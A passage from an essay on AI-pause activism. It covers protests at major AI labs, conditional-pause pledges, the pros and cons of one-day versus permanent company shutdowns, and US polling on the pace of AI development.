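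The marches have had narrower demands. In July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Hunter (2026) reports in *Photos*. The organisers wanted the heads of all three companies to promise publicly to pause if the others did. On 14 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered at OpenAI to call for a US-China treaty banning superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. Five days later, members of the group Stop AI blocked the entrance to Anthropic on the day its shares began trading, and police arrested four of them, KTVU reports.

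Some organisers believe an earlier protest pushed the companies towards such promises. After the protest, Anthropic published its June statement about a conditional pause, and OpenAI wrote that it expected coordination, including on slowing frontier development, to become more important. Both companies had their own reasons to write this, but the organisers say they have evidence, which they must keep private for now, that the protest was instrumental in OpenAI's case. They also mention a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. Months later a journalist asked its head, Demis Hassabis, the strikers' question about a conditional pause, and he answered it. Repeated public questions at least make it harder for a company's leader to avoid taking a position.

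A company that promises to pause if others do gives up nothing on the day it makes the promise, so the promise is an even weaker signal than a one-day shutdown. But unlike the shutdown, it creates a public standard that people can later hold the company to. The two would work better together, because a company that had made the promise could use the shutdown to show that it knows how to keep it.

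At the other extreme, some people argue that a leading AI company should close permanently and announce that it doesn't know how to make its product safe. That would be hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt. Supporters think governments would have to take the warning seriously, and that rivals who say they would slow down if others did would lose an excuse for not slowing down. They don't expect the closure to solve the coordination problem by itself.

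One objection is that a closed company can't do safety research. Supporters reply that it could instead stop building new models and spend its remaining resources on safety research and coordination. Another objection is that the public might not believe the company's explanation. If a struggling company closed, people would assume it had run out of money, so the signal would work only if it came from a company as successful as OpenAI or Anthropic. Shareholders might also sue. Supporters think Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh other goals against profit, would protect it, but they are less sure about OpenAI.

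Closing down for good would send by far the strongest signal, but a company can do it only once, and afterwards it has nothing to offer its rivals in return for slowing down. It would also remove a careful company from the race, which is Scott Alexander's objection to stopping alone. A one-day shutdown can be repeated, and it keeps the company in the race and able to bargain with its rivals.

### What the public wants

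In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right", and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Around 8 in 10 adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competition with China.

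These answers show that people are worried about speed, but someone who says "too fast" might want anything from a safety law to a permanent ban. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, is more relevant to a pause. Very few respondents thought AI should be stopped completely, and slowing it down was more popular, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slowdown unless China slows down too.

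A temporary halt falls between slowing down and stopping, so its popularity may depend heavily on how a pollster describes it. "Stop AI" would probably poll badly, and "pause training for a day to check safety" might poll well, partly because it would require so little of anyone. Support for a one-day pause wouldn't show that people support a six-month one.

The low turnout at the protests suggests that few people feel strongly enough about the issue to spend an afternoon protesting. A politician might reasonably conclude that voters would accept a pause but wouldn't punish anyone for failing to arrange one. A shutdown that left the chatbots running would hardly change that conclusion, because most voters would learn about it only if they read the news that day.
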